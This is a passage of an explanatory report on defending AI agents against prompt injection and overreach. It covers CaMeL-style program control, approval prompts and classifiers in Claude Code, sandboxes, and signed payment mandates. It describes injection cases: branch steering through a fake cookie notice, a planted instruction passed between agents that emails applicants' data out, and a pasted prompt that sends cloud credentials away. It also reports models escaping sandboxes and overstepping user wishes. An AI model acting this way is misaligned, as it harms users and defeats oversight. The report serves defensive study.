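Let P be the program, T(P) the set of tool-call sequences that P could make, and x everything untrusted that the agent reads. The sequence the agent makes, τ(P, x), is always a member of T(P). An attacker who controls x may influence which sequence in T(P) the agent makes, but cannot add a new one to the set. If the organisation also sets policies on data, every call in the sequence must satisfy them.

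This depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request is honest, including any text the user pastes into it.
- The tools and their descriptions are honest. A malicious description would reach the privileged model directly.
- Someone has tagged the data sources correctly and written suitable policies.
- The interpreter tracks the origin of data without gaps.

The guarantee also does not cover ordinary mistakes. If the privileged model misunderstands Maria's request and writes a program that pays every invoice twice, the interpreter runs it unless a policy forbids the second payment.

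Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the last assumption does not fully hold. In their main example, a program sets a variable called `rich` to true and changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never tags `rich` as depending on the balance. The program can then send an email if `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer text could make the value count as trusted. A program that handled an invoice's account number this way might lose the tag that the payment policy checks.

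These gaps weaken the policies on data, although an attacker can't simply insert such a program, because only the privileged model writes programs. But CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and the CaMeL paper names formal treatment as an important direction for future work.

### Tasks completed, attacks and cost

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. They compared it with Randori, an agent they built to put data tracking on a proven foundation. Some of CaMeL's attack runs did not finish, so the attack columns include only completed runs.

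| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, fixed program only | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with data policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL's policies on data reduce task completion much more than its fixed program does. With the policies on, CaMeL completed little more than half as many tasks as with them off. Garby and colleagues attribute this to restrictions so strict that many tasks become impossible. For example, three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and then take a sensitive action based on its contents, which a strict policy forbids.

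The attack figures are a poorer measure of the policies' value. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that would not normally appear in the program, so the fixed program alone should defeat it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed within the program, but it did so in only 3 of 282 runs with the policies off. The models evidently ignored most of the planted instructions. A false account number on an invoice contains no instruction for a model to ignore, so these results are not evidence that Maria's organisation can do without the policy.

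This comparison does not include an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL with one on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents. Without any data policies, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They had to add the exact format of each tool's output to that tool's description, because the privileged model must write code to handle results it never sees. The drop in completion rate seems to shrink as models get better at programming.

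Kolluri and colleagues, citing the CaMeL paper among others, put the loss on AgentDojo at up to 30% for defences of this kind. They think the usual comparison is unfair because a company that deployed an undefended agent would want a person to approve its consequential actions. When they counted only tasks that an agent finished without such approval, simple data tracking improved the result.

CaMeL can also be slow and expensive. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that tasks on a Gemini model took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL, compared with 11 without a defence. CaMeL also used about 12 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. On a Llama model, the time rose from 14 to 105 seconds and token use rose about fourfold.

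In tests reported in *CapLite* (2026), 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 676 against Progent, but Progent completed more tasks under attack (40.6%, compared with about 29% for CaMeL). No attacks succeeded against the paper's own system, also called CapLite, which does not rely on a model to write its security rules. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost. An organisation that needs CaMeL's level of protection may therefore be able to get it for less, although these results come from CapLite's own developers and cover only small models.

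### The program as a permission list

CaMeL in effect writes a conventional script for every request. The script's calls make up G, the permissions granted, and G is complete before the agent reads anything. The better of the two invoice programs uses four operations instead of the original example's five, because it never opens an invoice. A conventional script could do everything this program does, but Maria gets this program by asking in ordinary language.

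G is only as narrow as the program. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that the privileged model sometimes wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to one of the agent's tools. Control-flow integrity held because the program allowed every action, but whoever wrote the file could choose the actions. Two attacks succeeded this way with the data policies off.

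Branches raise a similar problem. In Maria's case, a branch that reads a credit note if the approved invoice lists one would fix the shortfall. But an overly thorough model might also write a branch that updates the supplier's record if the invoice says the supplier has changed banks. An attacker could then use the invoice to trigger that update without adding any new action to the program.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call the manipulation of such choices branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Since the privileged model can't see the screen, it must write branches for every situation it can anticipate. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and about half the steps were fallbacks that did not run. In one attack, a fake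 cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to a malicious site. The program had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the click was within the plan. Neither of the two extra checks they tried reliably stopped such attacks.

The design works worst when the next step depends on what the agent has just read. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find out why a service is crashing. The evidence may be in a log nobody mentioned, and only that log shows which code to inspect next, so a program written at the start cannot list those files. Even a routine task can fail if a web service has moved to a new address, because the agent keeps calling the old one. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a change of plan, so the benchmark probably understates how often this problem would arise in real work.

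Maria's dispute with a supplier is an intermediate case. A program could open all the correspondence with supplier 118, have the quarantined model draft a settlement, and save the draft for her. The program would read widely but change little, as in the earlier compromise. But if one letter refers to a delivery record in the warehouse system, the program has no step for fetching it.

### Plans that can change

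Researchers have tried several ways to restore some flexibility. Foerster and colleagues keep the single program but prepare it for more situations. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, their system retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked, and 28% with one attempt. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a variant that consulted the planning model again at every step used 29.6 times as many. The single-program version preserves control-flow integrity, but branch steering remains possible.

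Prudentia, an agent by Kolluri and colleagues, lets the planning model read untrusted data when it needs to. It builds on Fides, an earlier system that hides untrusted data in variables much as CaMeL does. After the model reads untrusted data like an invoice, the software treats its later decisions as untrusted and requires a person to approve consequential actions such as payments. The user can instead endorse the document (declare it trustworthy) before the model reads it, so one endorsement replaces ten approvals for an email containing ten tasks.

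With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human involvement, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. Prudentia still guarantees that untrusted data cannot lead to a consequential action without a person's agreement, but that person may not notice a problem. If Maria endorses a doctored invoice, the planning model reads the hidden sentence as trusted text and can change the bank details without further approval from her.

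In Randori, the privileged model decides on endorsements while writing the program, before it sees any outside data. It first practises in a simulated environment and corrects its errors, so failures during the real run do not feed back into the plan. Removing endorsement reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 of 48 on the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 on MiMo-v2.5. Garby and colleagues proved, using software that checks each step, that endorsement cannot leak secrets, but endorsed data can still mislead the agent. Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so looser rules may partly explain its advantage in completed tasks.

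*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which an isolated model lists the actions that the request requires and the agent then works as usual. Software compares each action with the list, and another language model judges those that do not match exactly. This model can accept harmless variations, but the protection then depends on its judgement. Xiang and colleagues also want a model to judge changes of plan, but would show it only a structured description of the change, without the text that prompted it. They accept that relying on a model's judgement rules out a complete formal guarantee, and argue that general-purpose agents should instead aim to make easy attacks fail. This seems a reasonable aim for debugging, but there is little reason to give up the stronger guarantee for Maria's payments, where the program can be written beforehand.

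### Other agents and outside services

The guarantee can also fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three CaMeL agents, each protected separately, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents kept it away from their privileged models, but the coordinating agent put the summary in a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

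Multi-CaMeL addresses this by splitting each message into trusted instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and data, which keeps its tags and stays hidden from that model. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the change reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points. The guarantee therefore holds when agents delegate tasks, provided that every agent follows the same protocol. An organisation cannot assume that a supplier's agent does.

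CaMeL does not address how an agent identifies itself to the services it uses. The finance system receives a payment request and whatever token the agent holds, but not the program or the tags. Maria's organisation therefore still needs a delegated token that names both her and the agent. The agent's account may also still have all 24 permissions, because only the interpreter limits its actions, and a thief who copied the token could then use all of them.

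Because the program lists the possible calls before the run starts, software could use it to request a token that covers only those operations, and the finance system would then enforce the same limit independently. Foerster and colleagues note that a person could also inspect or approve the program before it runs. Maria would have to read Python or trust a summary of it, and she would approve the steps without seeing each amount and account the program will use.

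## Approval prompts and sandboxes in coding agents

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands to write and repair software, often on the developer's own computer. Its next command usually depends on the result of the last one, so a model can rarely write the whole sequence in advance, as CaMeL requires. Makers of coding agents have mostly dealt with this by asking a person to approve actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller. These developers provide much of the evidence on how human approval works in practice.

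### One command under each permission mode

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has several permission modes that determine what it can do without asking. Suppose Daniel, a developer in Maria's organisation, asks the agent to correct how the payment software handles credit notes. A test fails, and the agent proposes a command that uploads the test data, including real supplier records, to an outside debugging service. The table shows what happens to that command under the modes described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

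| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading | Daniel sees the command and allows or refuses it |
| Manual, with an "allow" rule for the upload tool | Reading, and commands that match the rule | It runs without Daniel seeing it |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus edits and common file commands in the project folder | Daniel still gets a prompt |
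| Plan | Reading and exploring, with no edits until Daniel approves a plan | A classifier reviews it, or Daniel gets a prompt if the classifier is unavailable |
| Auto | Whatever the classifier, a second AI model, judges acceptable | The classifier should block it, because it sends sensitive data outside |
| Don't ask | Only actions that need no approval or match an "allow" rule | Claude Code refuses it |
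| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | It runs |

Claude Code's sandbox is a separate setting from these modes. By default, a sandboxed command has no network access, so the upload fails unless Daniel or the classifier approves the destination.

Daniel could also write a "deny" rule for the upload tool, which would block it in every mode. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces such rules itself, much as a policy engine would, whereas an instruction in a prompt only influences what the model tries to do. In auto mode, the classifier also treats "don't upload anything" as a reason to block the command, but it loses that instruction if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long conversation.

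In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions from manual mode to auto mode on most of its plans, partly because it had concluded that people approve actions too readily.

### Whether people notice dangerous requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and adds that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. These figures come from the developer, which benefits commercially when agents run longer without stopping.

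A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because an attentive developer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

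Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but people who approve quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer protecting real code might refuse more of these commands.

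People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these. They were also selective: 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip.

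Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, the day was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary coding. Yan's result is therefore better evidence of what people can notice under good conditions than of what developers usually notice.

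Surveys and smaller studies suggest that developers who are cautious in other ways aren't more careful with approval prompts. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% did so. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, compared with 43% among the others. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because the heaviest users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

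In a controlled programming study with 36 participants, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people were often highly confident even when they missed silent defects in an agent's work. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) found that people were just as willing to delegate tasks after watching attacks on agents that operate on-screen interfaces, possibly because they hadn't noticed the attacks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

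### What a better prompt can do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Maria's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice rows into the report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so an approval prompt for this step alone gives the user no reason to refuse.

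Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers equally into four groups and showed each group such requests in a different kind of prompt. Each group judged 120 unsafe requests and 120 safe ones. The last column is the number of safe requests approved divided by the number of unsafe requests approved.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
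| A short description of the action | 66 | 110 | 1.7 |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 52 | 108 | 2.1 |
| The same, with the user's original limits and a full log | 39 | 105 | 2.7 |
| The facts from the previous row, arranged to show their combined consequence | 29 | 103 | 3.6 |

Reviewers clearly made better decisions when they had more information. The advantage of the consequence summary over the log is less certain, because its statistical interval includes the possibility of no difference and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. When a violation depended on a chain of several files, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

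Better prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the summary, so a hundred prompts with summaries would take about 55 minutes. A developer who faces hundreds in a session is unlikely to keep spending that long on each one.

### Why habitual approval is weak evidence

An approval is evidence of a decision only if the person would probably have refused an action they did not want. The ratio in the table measures this by dividing the approval rate for safe requests by the rate for unsafe ones. At a ratio of 1, people approve both equally often, so a recorded approval is no evidence that the request was safe. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If they also approved every safe one, the ratio would reach its maximum of 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16. After 50 prompts, the maximum would be about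 1.05.

Suppose Daniel approves the upload out of habit and the supplier records leak. The log correctly shows that he clicked "allow", so he cannot credibly deny approving the command, though he can credibly say he did not understand what it would do. Habitual approval fails to prevent the leak and also leaves a misleading record, because an investigator may treat the click as Daniel's considered decision and look no further. Many teams would not have even that record, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing agent actions.

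Fisher and Galluzzo compare an agent's approval prompts to "MFA bombing", an attack that sends someone repeated login prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the target of that attack can simply refuse any login they did not start. Daniel started the agent's work, and most of its requests serve his task, so refusing them all would stop the work he wants done.

### Automatic approval by a classifier

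In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the developer's rules. It then allows most reading and editing in the project folder and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier's fast first stage leans towards blocking, and its slower second stage rechecks only the actions the first stage flagged.

As Anthropic originally described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Hidden text in a document or a persuasive explanation from the agent therefore can't influence the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't tell whether a value in a command came from a trusted record or a stranger's web page, or whether the model made it up.

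Anthropic published these error rates for the full system:

| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allowed the attempt | 5.7% |

The second set had only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. It also sometimes relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

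Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against that second inference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than a stable preference. A classifier trained on careless approvals would treat them as consent. The researchers also want tools to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

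Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed, so this result reflects the models' resistance more than the classifier's.

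The classifier is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise skip every prompt, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews each action carefully.

### Asking only about serious actions

Fewer prompts might leave people with more attention for the important ones. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing clearly whether an action can be undone.

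Yan tested one version of the idea by having about a third of the participants choose a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. Their prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. When the assistant asked to do something beyond the task, they agreed 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group.

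So fewer prompts did not make these participants more careful. The experiment is not decisive, because the prompts people saw depended on their own rules, and Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended. The day was also too short to cause much fatigue, and the categories were so broad that a $12 insurance policy fell under the same rule as larger purchases. An organisation that reserved prompts for large payments might do better, particularly if it wrote the rules itself.

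Software must also recognise which actions are serious. Yan's model for sorting tools into categories would have failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should cover. The seriousness of an action can also depend on circumstances. Deleting a file is harmless if the project's version history contains a copy, but may be irreversible if Daniel has not saved his latest changes there. Claude Code now checks for such unsaved changes before the classifier reviews a command that could discard them.

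### Approving the plan

Claude Code's plan mode resembles the "flight plan" that NIST mentions. The agent explores the project and writes a proposal, which Daniel can edit, approve or send back. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably read plans more closely, because a plan describes the goal and approach in terms developers can judge. Closer reading is not the only reason for the gap, since plans may also contain more to object to, and sending one back is an ordinary way to improve it.

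Approving a plan also does not limit the agent to the steps in it. When Daniel approves one, Claude Code leaves plan mode and switches the session to another mode, such as auto, whose checks then determine what the agent may do. For example, if he approves "fix the credit-note calculation and run the tests", the plan does not determine whether the agent may upload test data when a test fails. CaMeL's interpreter, by contrast, can only run the calls in its program.

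Making the plan binding would solve this, but an agent that is debugging might then have to stop every few minutes. Plan approval therefore works best for choosing a direction, and it needs a separate limit on what the agent can do.

### Freedom inside a boundary

A sandbox can limit what a coding agent does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries that the operating system enforces on every command and any program the command starts. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and it can connect to the internet only through a proxy that restricts it to approved destinations. The boundaries depend on each other because without the network limit, an agent could send out a secret key it had read, and without the file limit, it could change system files and escape the sandbox.

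In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, but the security argument does not depend on it. In the earlier notation, Daniel no longer has to predict N, the permissions the task will need, one command at a time. Instead, he chooses the boundary of G by asking what the worst action inside it could do. If the agent can reach only a copy of the project, with no network and no secrets, the worst it can do is ruin that copy, so Daniel can let it run commands that nobody foresaw.

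A sandbox's limit fails when something valuable is inside it or a permitted route leads out of it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both. In one case, an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The sandbox had to allow connections to that service for the product to work. Anthropic fixed the problem by also checking whose credential each request carried.

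In the other case, a member of Anthropic's security team tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that told the agent, among other things, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had little to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented this. Anthropic does this for the cloud version of Claude Code, where a proxy outside the sandbox holds the real code-repository credential and adds it only after checking, for instance, that the agent is writing to the right branch.

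This remedy stops working when the task is to change a live system. If Daniel wants the agent to update the production payments database, the agent needs some way to write to it. A proxy can hold the password and block commands that delete whole tables, but it may not be able to tell a correct change to 4,000 payment records from an incorrect one. Testing the change on a copy first helps if the copy behaves like the real database.

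A sandbox also has to withstand the agent itself, since Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes escaped one to complete a task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. Strong isolation can also hide the agent from a company's monitoring software, as Anthropic found when it ran another product, Claude Cowork, in a virtual machine.

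### The case for approving high-risk actions one by one

The best argument for keeping individual approval is that the evidence against it comes mostly from people who answer many routine prompts. Reviewing a production change once a week is different if the reviewer sees the exact change and its consequence. Yan's participants blocked most overreach under fairly good conditions, and reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved less than half as many unsafe requests with the best prompt as with the worst. A person may also know something that isn't available to any classifier or sandbox, such as that the finance team is closing its accounts that afternoon. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

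However, adding a person may add little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. A second check helps only if the reviewer has enough time and information and is willing to refuse.

Daniel's agent could therefore write and test the change to the payments database in a sandbox, without any production credential. A colleague who had not spent the day approving the agent's commands could then compare the tested change with the request and release it, in line with the separation of duties that NIST recommends. If that colleague received forty such changes a day, approving them would probably become as habitual as it was for Daniel.

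## Payment mandates and audit logs: recording what a person approved

When Daniel clicks "allow", his computer records the approval. The shop, card network and bank have no reason to trust that record, yet each must decide whether to accept a purchase that an agent makes for someone they cannot see. Payment companies have therefore developed the most detailed methods for binding an agent's action to a person's decision. Their main tool is the mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may buy.

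Google announced the best-documented scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since transferred the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in without passwords (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop it. AP2, currently at version 0.2, is a contribution to a future standard. Early coverage such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* uses the older names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

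### Signatures and verifiable credentials

To sign a document digitally, software first computes the document's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly this text, but not who used the key or whether they read the text.

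A verifiable credential is a set of signed statements that a recipient can check in this way. For example, Maria's bank might issue a credential with a signed statement that a particular card and signing key belong to her. AP2's mandates are also verifiable credentials.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The agent drafts the mandate, but a separate "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows the draft to the person, authenticates them and creates the signed version. The trusted surface must not use a language model.

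AP2 allows two arrangements for the signing key. In the first, the trusted surface uses a key linked to a credential from an outside issuer, such as the bank. In the second, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after obtaining the person's consent. The documentation's sample mandates use the second, which is simpler but gives weaker evidence. The signature proves only that the company vouches for Maria's approval, and the company may have an interest in the dispute. A key that only Maria can use is better for non-repudiation, the standard in control AU-10.

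### What each party signs and sees

A purchase under AP2 produces five signed documents.

| Document | Who signs it | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | The items and the price | The agent |
| Checkout mandate | The person, or the agent within limits the person approved | The checkout and its hash | Merchant |
| Payment mandate | The person, or the agent within limits the person approved | Payee, amount, payment method and the checkout's hash | Credential provider, merchant's payment processor and, where applicable, card network |
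| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Whether the merchant accepted the order | The agent |
| Payment receipt | Merchant's payment processor | Whether the payment succeeded | The agent, credential provider and possibly the network |

The credential provider is the company that supplies the means of payment, often a digital wallet. Like the network, it can see that Maria is paying a certain shop $199 but not what she is buying. The hash in both mandates lets an investigator match the payment to the items later. However, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how a bank would retrieve them in a dispute.

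In ordinary card payments, merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A bank may therefore know what an agent spent but not what the customer allowed.

### Confirming a purchase or setting limits for later

If Maria is present when the agent buys something, the purchase goes like this:

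1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. Maria sees the final items and price and confirms with, say, a fingerprint. The trusted surface creates the signed mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against its own offer and takes the payment.

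This is close to ordinary online shopping, and AP2's developers note that an ordinary checkout can often replace it. Mandates matter more when Maria wants the agent to buy something while she is away. She approves "open" mandates, which contain limits, an expiry time and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its private key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider use ordinary software to check the purchase against the limits that concern them. A thief who copied an open mandate could not use it without the agent's private key.

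The key links the purchase to the agent that Maria authorised, but the merchant cannot learn from it who built that agent or whether it is reliable. AP2 leaves those questions to other protocols. It also does not yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to a second agent.

### An offer that meets every limit

In the sample purchase in AP2's documentation, an agent buys a pair of limited-edition gold trainers for $199 under a mandate with a $200 cap, one permitted seller and a one-hour expiry. Suppose Maria wants the same trainers for her sister's birthday on Saturday. On Thursday she approves a mandate her agent drafted, with two permitted sellers, and goes into a meeting. At 16:10 the agent finds an offer.

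| Limit in the mandate | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No more than $200 | $199 | Within the limit |
| From Harbour Sports or Northside Shoes | Northside Shoes | Within the limit |
| Before 18:00 on Thursday | 16:10 on Thursday | Within the limit |
| One pair of the gold trainers, women's size 9 | One such pair | Within the limit |
| No limit on delivery | Standard shipping, arriving next Wednesday | Nothing to check |

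The agent buys the trainers, and they arrive four days after the birthday. Three claims about this purchase are easy to confuse:

- **Maria approved this text.** Her signature proves this, if only she can use the key and the trusted surface showed her the text it signed.
- **The purchase falls within the text.** The merchant and the credential provider can establish this by checking the price, seller, time and item.
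- **Maria intended this purchase.** She did not, and no signature or check could have revealed that, because the birthday was not in the text.

Let A be the purchases the mandate allows and W the purchases Maria wants. The mandate allows the late trainers but Maria doesn't want them, so they are in A \ W, the counterpart of excess permission. She would gladly have paid the extra $5 for a $205 pair with overnight delivery, but the mandate doesn't allow it, so that pair is in W \ A. Writing a mandate is therefore another form of the least-privilege problem, because someone has to predict which limits will matter.

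AP2 defines limits on sellers, items, amounts, total budgets, payment methods, repeat purchases and payment dates, but not on delivery dates or the right to return an item. Developers can define new limits, and a merchant's software must treat any limit it does not recognise as failed. The merchant can then ask for Maria's direct approval. This default is sensible, but it only helps if someone has thought to include a limit on the delivery date. AP2 requires the agent to repeat its interpretation of Maria's request back to her, which gives her a chance to notice the omission.

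A budget leaves even more decisions to the agent when a task involves many choices. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of booking a holiday for under $3,000, where the agent may choose a nonrefundable fare or add insurance without asking. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms the merchant offered and what the agent accepted, and stops expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person agrees.

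Even the first two claims can fail. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, argued at the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate conference that a passkey alone cannot show whether a person or an agent approved something. This is a risk if the agent can operate the screen where Maria confirms purchases. A live face check would strengthen the evidence that she approved the text, but the text could still omit the delivery date.

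The second claim can fail if the agent uses the mandate twice. Suppose it buys one pair from Harbour Sports and another from Northside Shoes. Each purchase passes on its own, but together they cost $398. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt. The credential provider may also reject the second payment, but AP2 does not require it to.

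### Comparable schemes

EMVCo, the body that manages the technical specifications for card payments, has proposed "Intent Services", a shared record of what a consumer has authorised, to address the problem of repeated use. Payment companies could consult the record to see how much of a budget an agent has already spent, which a signature on a single mandate cannot show. The proposal is part of a draft framework open for comment until 30 September 2026.

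Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a record that links a consumer's identity, instructions and resulting purchase. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes it as compatible with AP2, and Mastercard has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. At least one live purchase has used it, when an agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions its user had given in advance.

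American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence on 13 October 2026. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) explains that the customer approves instructions, such as a merchant and maximum budget, and Amex then issues a token that represents those instructions. The agent exchanges this token for a payment credential that replaces the card number. The card issuer therefore learns before the purchase, rather than during a dispute, what the customer approved. Amex said the framework had no live integrations yet.

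There is little practical experience with any of these schemes. Mastercard's chief executive said agent purchases were in their "early days" and volumes were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

### Logs that reveal alteration

A mandate records one decision. To reconstruct everything that followed, an investigator needs a log, and someone with access to an ordinary log can change or delete entries. Chaining the entries with hashes makes this detectable. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are three records, H is the hash function and "‖" joins two pieces of data, the software computes:

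h₁ = H(r₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃)

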